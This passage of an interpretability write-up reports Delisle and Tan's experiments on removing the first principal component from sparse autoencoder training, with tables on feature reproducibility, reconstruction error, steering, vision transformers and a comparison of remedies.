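The bypass of Delisle and Tan leaves the SAE's design unchanged and handles PC1 separately. They calculate the PC1 direction $v_1$ and the mean $\mu$ from training activations. For each activation, they compute its coefficient along PC1 and give the SAE only the rest:

$$c = v_1\cdot(x-\mu), \qquad x' = x-\mu-c\,v_1, \qquad \hat x = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}(x') + c\,v_1.$$

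The model still receives the exact PC1 signal, but the SAE no longer has to build it out of tiles.

For an existing SAE, they propose a post-hoc version that leaves the SAE unchanged and excludes from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, post-hoc | Top 50 shared, bypass | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass |
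|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Both versions make the top of the ranking far more reproducible, so retraining isn't necessary if only the ranking matters. Only the bypass improves reconstruction, and the improvement is large only in Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.065 nats with the bypass, compared with 0.115 for the standard SAE.

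Part of the improvement comes from the extra coefficient $c$, which doesn't count toward the SAE's limit of 64 active features. When Delisle and Tan lowered the limit to 63, Qwen2.5-7B kept 99% of its reduction in content FVU, and three other models kept between 68% and 80%.

The gain in reproducibility depends on removing PC1 specifically. Delisle and Tan tested this with crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, such as those from two layers. Removing PC1 raised the share of recurring top features from 3–4% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction left it at 1–3%. Removing more components doesn't seem necessary. In Pythia-160M, the share rose from 4% to 86% without PC1 and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed up to 50 components.

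The bypass is also unnecessary where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred without the bypass.

A simpler idea is to start training with one feature pointing along PC1. In GPT-2, this raised sharing among the top features from 5.5% to 68% and nearly eliminated tiles, but content FVU rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

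### Does removing PC1 give better features?

Features that recur across training runs aren't necessarily more meaningful. When Delisle and Tan repeated their automated interpretability test after the bypass, the average AUC for the top 100 features rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. But it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B.

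Llama's average score may have dropped because it lost features that were easy to describe, rather than because its other features became harder to understand. Many of its PC1-aligned features are active almost only at the BOS token, so a description such as "active at the start of the text" would predict their activations very well.

The bypass changed the accuracy of 20-feature probes by less than one percentage point in every model, averaged over four text classification tasks. Single-feature probes improved in some models and got worse in others. The gains from whitening and cosine scoring on single-feature probes may therefore have a different cause, although those studies used other tasks and larger SAEs.

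The practical benefit was clearest in a steering test on sentences whose verb should be "is" or "are". Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched its preferred verb, and if it kept the original verb when the copied values came from a sentence where only another noun had changed.

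| Model | Standard | Post-hoc | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Doubling the size of the edit raised the post-hoc method's success rate to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen2.5-7B, while the standard rankings stayed below 1%. A single feature worked nearly as well as five. The post-hoc method uses the same SAEs as the standard rankings, so those SAEs already had suitable features, but tiles had pushed them out of the top 50.

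The benefit doesn't extend to every task. On a test of identifying who receives something in a sentence, success rose from 0.4% to about 12% in GPT-2 with the post-hoc ranking, but stayed below 4% in the other models.

### Vision transformers

Delisle and Tan found the same distortion in the vision transformer DINOv2-base. They trained SAEs on image patch activations from a middle layer, with and without registers, which are extra tokens that can take over massive activations from the patches. They also tested adding a register to the already trained model and sending it the output of the neurons that produce the large values.

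| Setting | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| No registers, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 8.5% | 34.9% |

Registers change the model's activations, which makes total FVU a reliable measure of reconstruction error. Total FVU rises from 1.3% to 42.8%, mostly because PC1 no longer hides that error. Content FVU also rises, but its values with and without registers aren't directly comparable because the patches no longer contain the same information.

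Neither registers nor the bypass made features more reproducible here: the share of all features that recurred fell from 28.8% to 16.6% with the bypass and to 15.9% with trained registers. This measure covers every feature, whereas the large gains in language models were among the top-ranked features. The SAEs were also trained on only 512 images, so the result is tentative.

### What a dictionary without PC1 leaves out

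The model's predictions depend on the signal that these methods set aside. To measure how much, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with either the mean over all tokens or the mean over tokens at the same position. The table gives the prediction loss in nats.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall mean | Mean for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
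| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B seem to rely on little information from PC1 beyond whether a token comes first. For Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, position isn't enough, probably because these models also rely on PC1 to distinguish which later tokens are spike tokens.

The bypass protects the model's predictions by passing the PC1 coefficient through unchanged, but the SAE's features no longer fully describe that coefficient. A researcher using these features to trace how a token becomes an attention sink would miss the most important part. Treating the coefficient as one extra feature largely solves this, since it is a single number with a known direction. Filtering by norm loses more information, because the SAE then provides no usable description of spike tokens.

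PC1 also carries some information about position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on full activations predicted the logarithm of a token's position with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.74 after removing PC1. But the text classification probes described earlier performed almost as well without PC1, so whether removing it matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Choosing a remedy

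Delisle and Tan compared several of these methods under the same training settings. The results in the table include spike tokens, and the bypass uses 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient. Loss is the model's prediction loss, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Method | GPT-2, content FVU | GPT-2, loss | Qwen2.5-7B, content FVU | Qwen2.5-7B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
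| Standard | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Normalizing each token | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Filtering by norm | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| PC1 bypass | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |

In GPT-2, the bypass barely changes reconstruction, so the main reason to use it is reproducibility. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bypass and whitening both improve reconstruction considerably. For an existing SAE, the option that takes the least compute is to apply the post-hoc exclusion and report content FVU.

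| Remedy | What it fixes | What it loses or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all activations | Different scales between layers | Leaves outliers just as dominant |
| Normalizing each token | The influence of long tokens on training and scores | Discards length; errors grow again in the original space |
| Leaving out the first token | PC1's dominance in GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token | Misses later spike tokens, as in Qwen2.5-7B |
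| Filtering by norm | PC1's dominance wherever the cutoff catches all spike tokens | Fails on the removed tokens; the right cutoff varies by layer |
| Whitening | Unequal variance; improves single-feature probes | Can amplify noise; raises total error |
| Cosine scoring | The advantage of long tokens in feature selection | Does worse on sentiment; total FVU can still mislead |
| PC1 bypass | Unstable top features; content error, especially in Qwen2.5-7B | Requires retraining; leaves PC1 out of the dictionary |
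| Post-hoc exclusion | Unstable top features, without retraining | Leaves reconstruction unchanged |
| Registers in vision transformers | PC1's dominance among image patches | Changes the model's activations |
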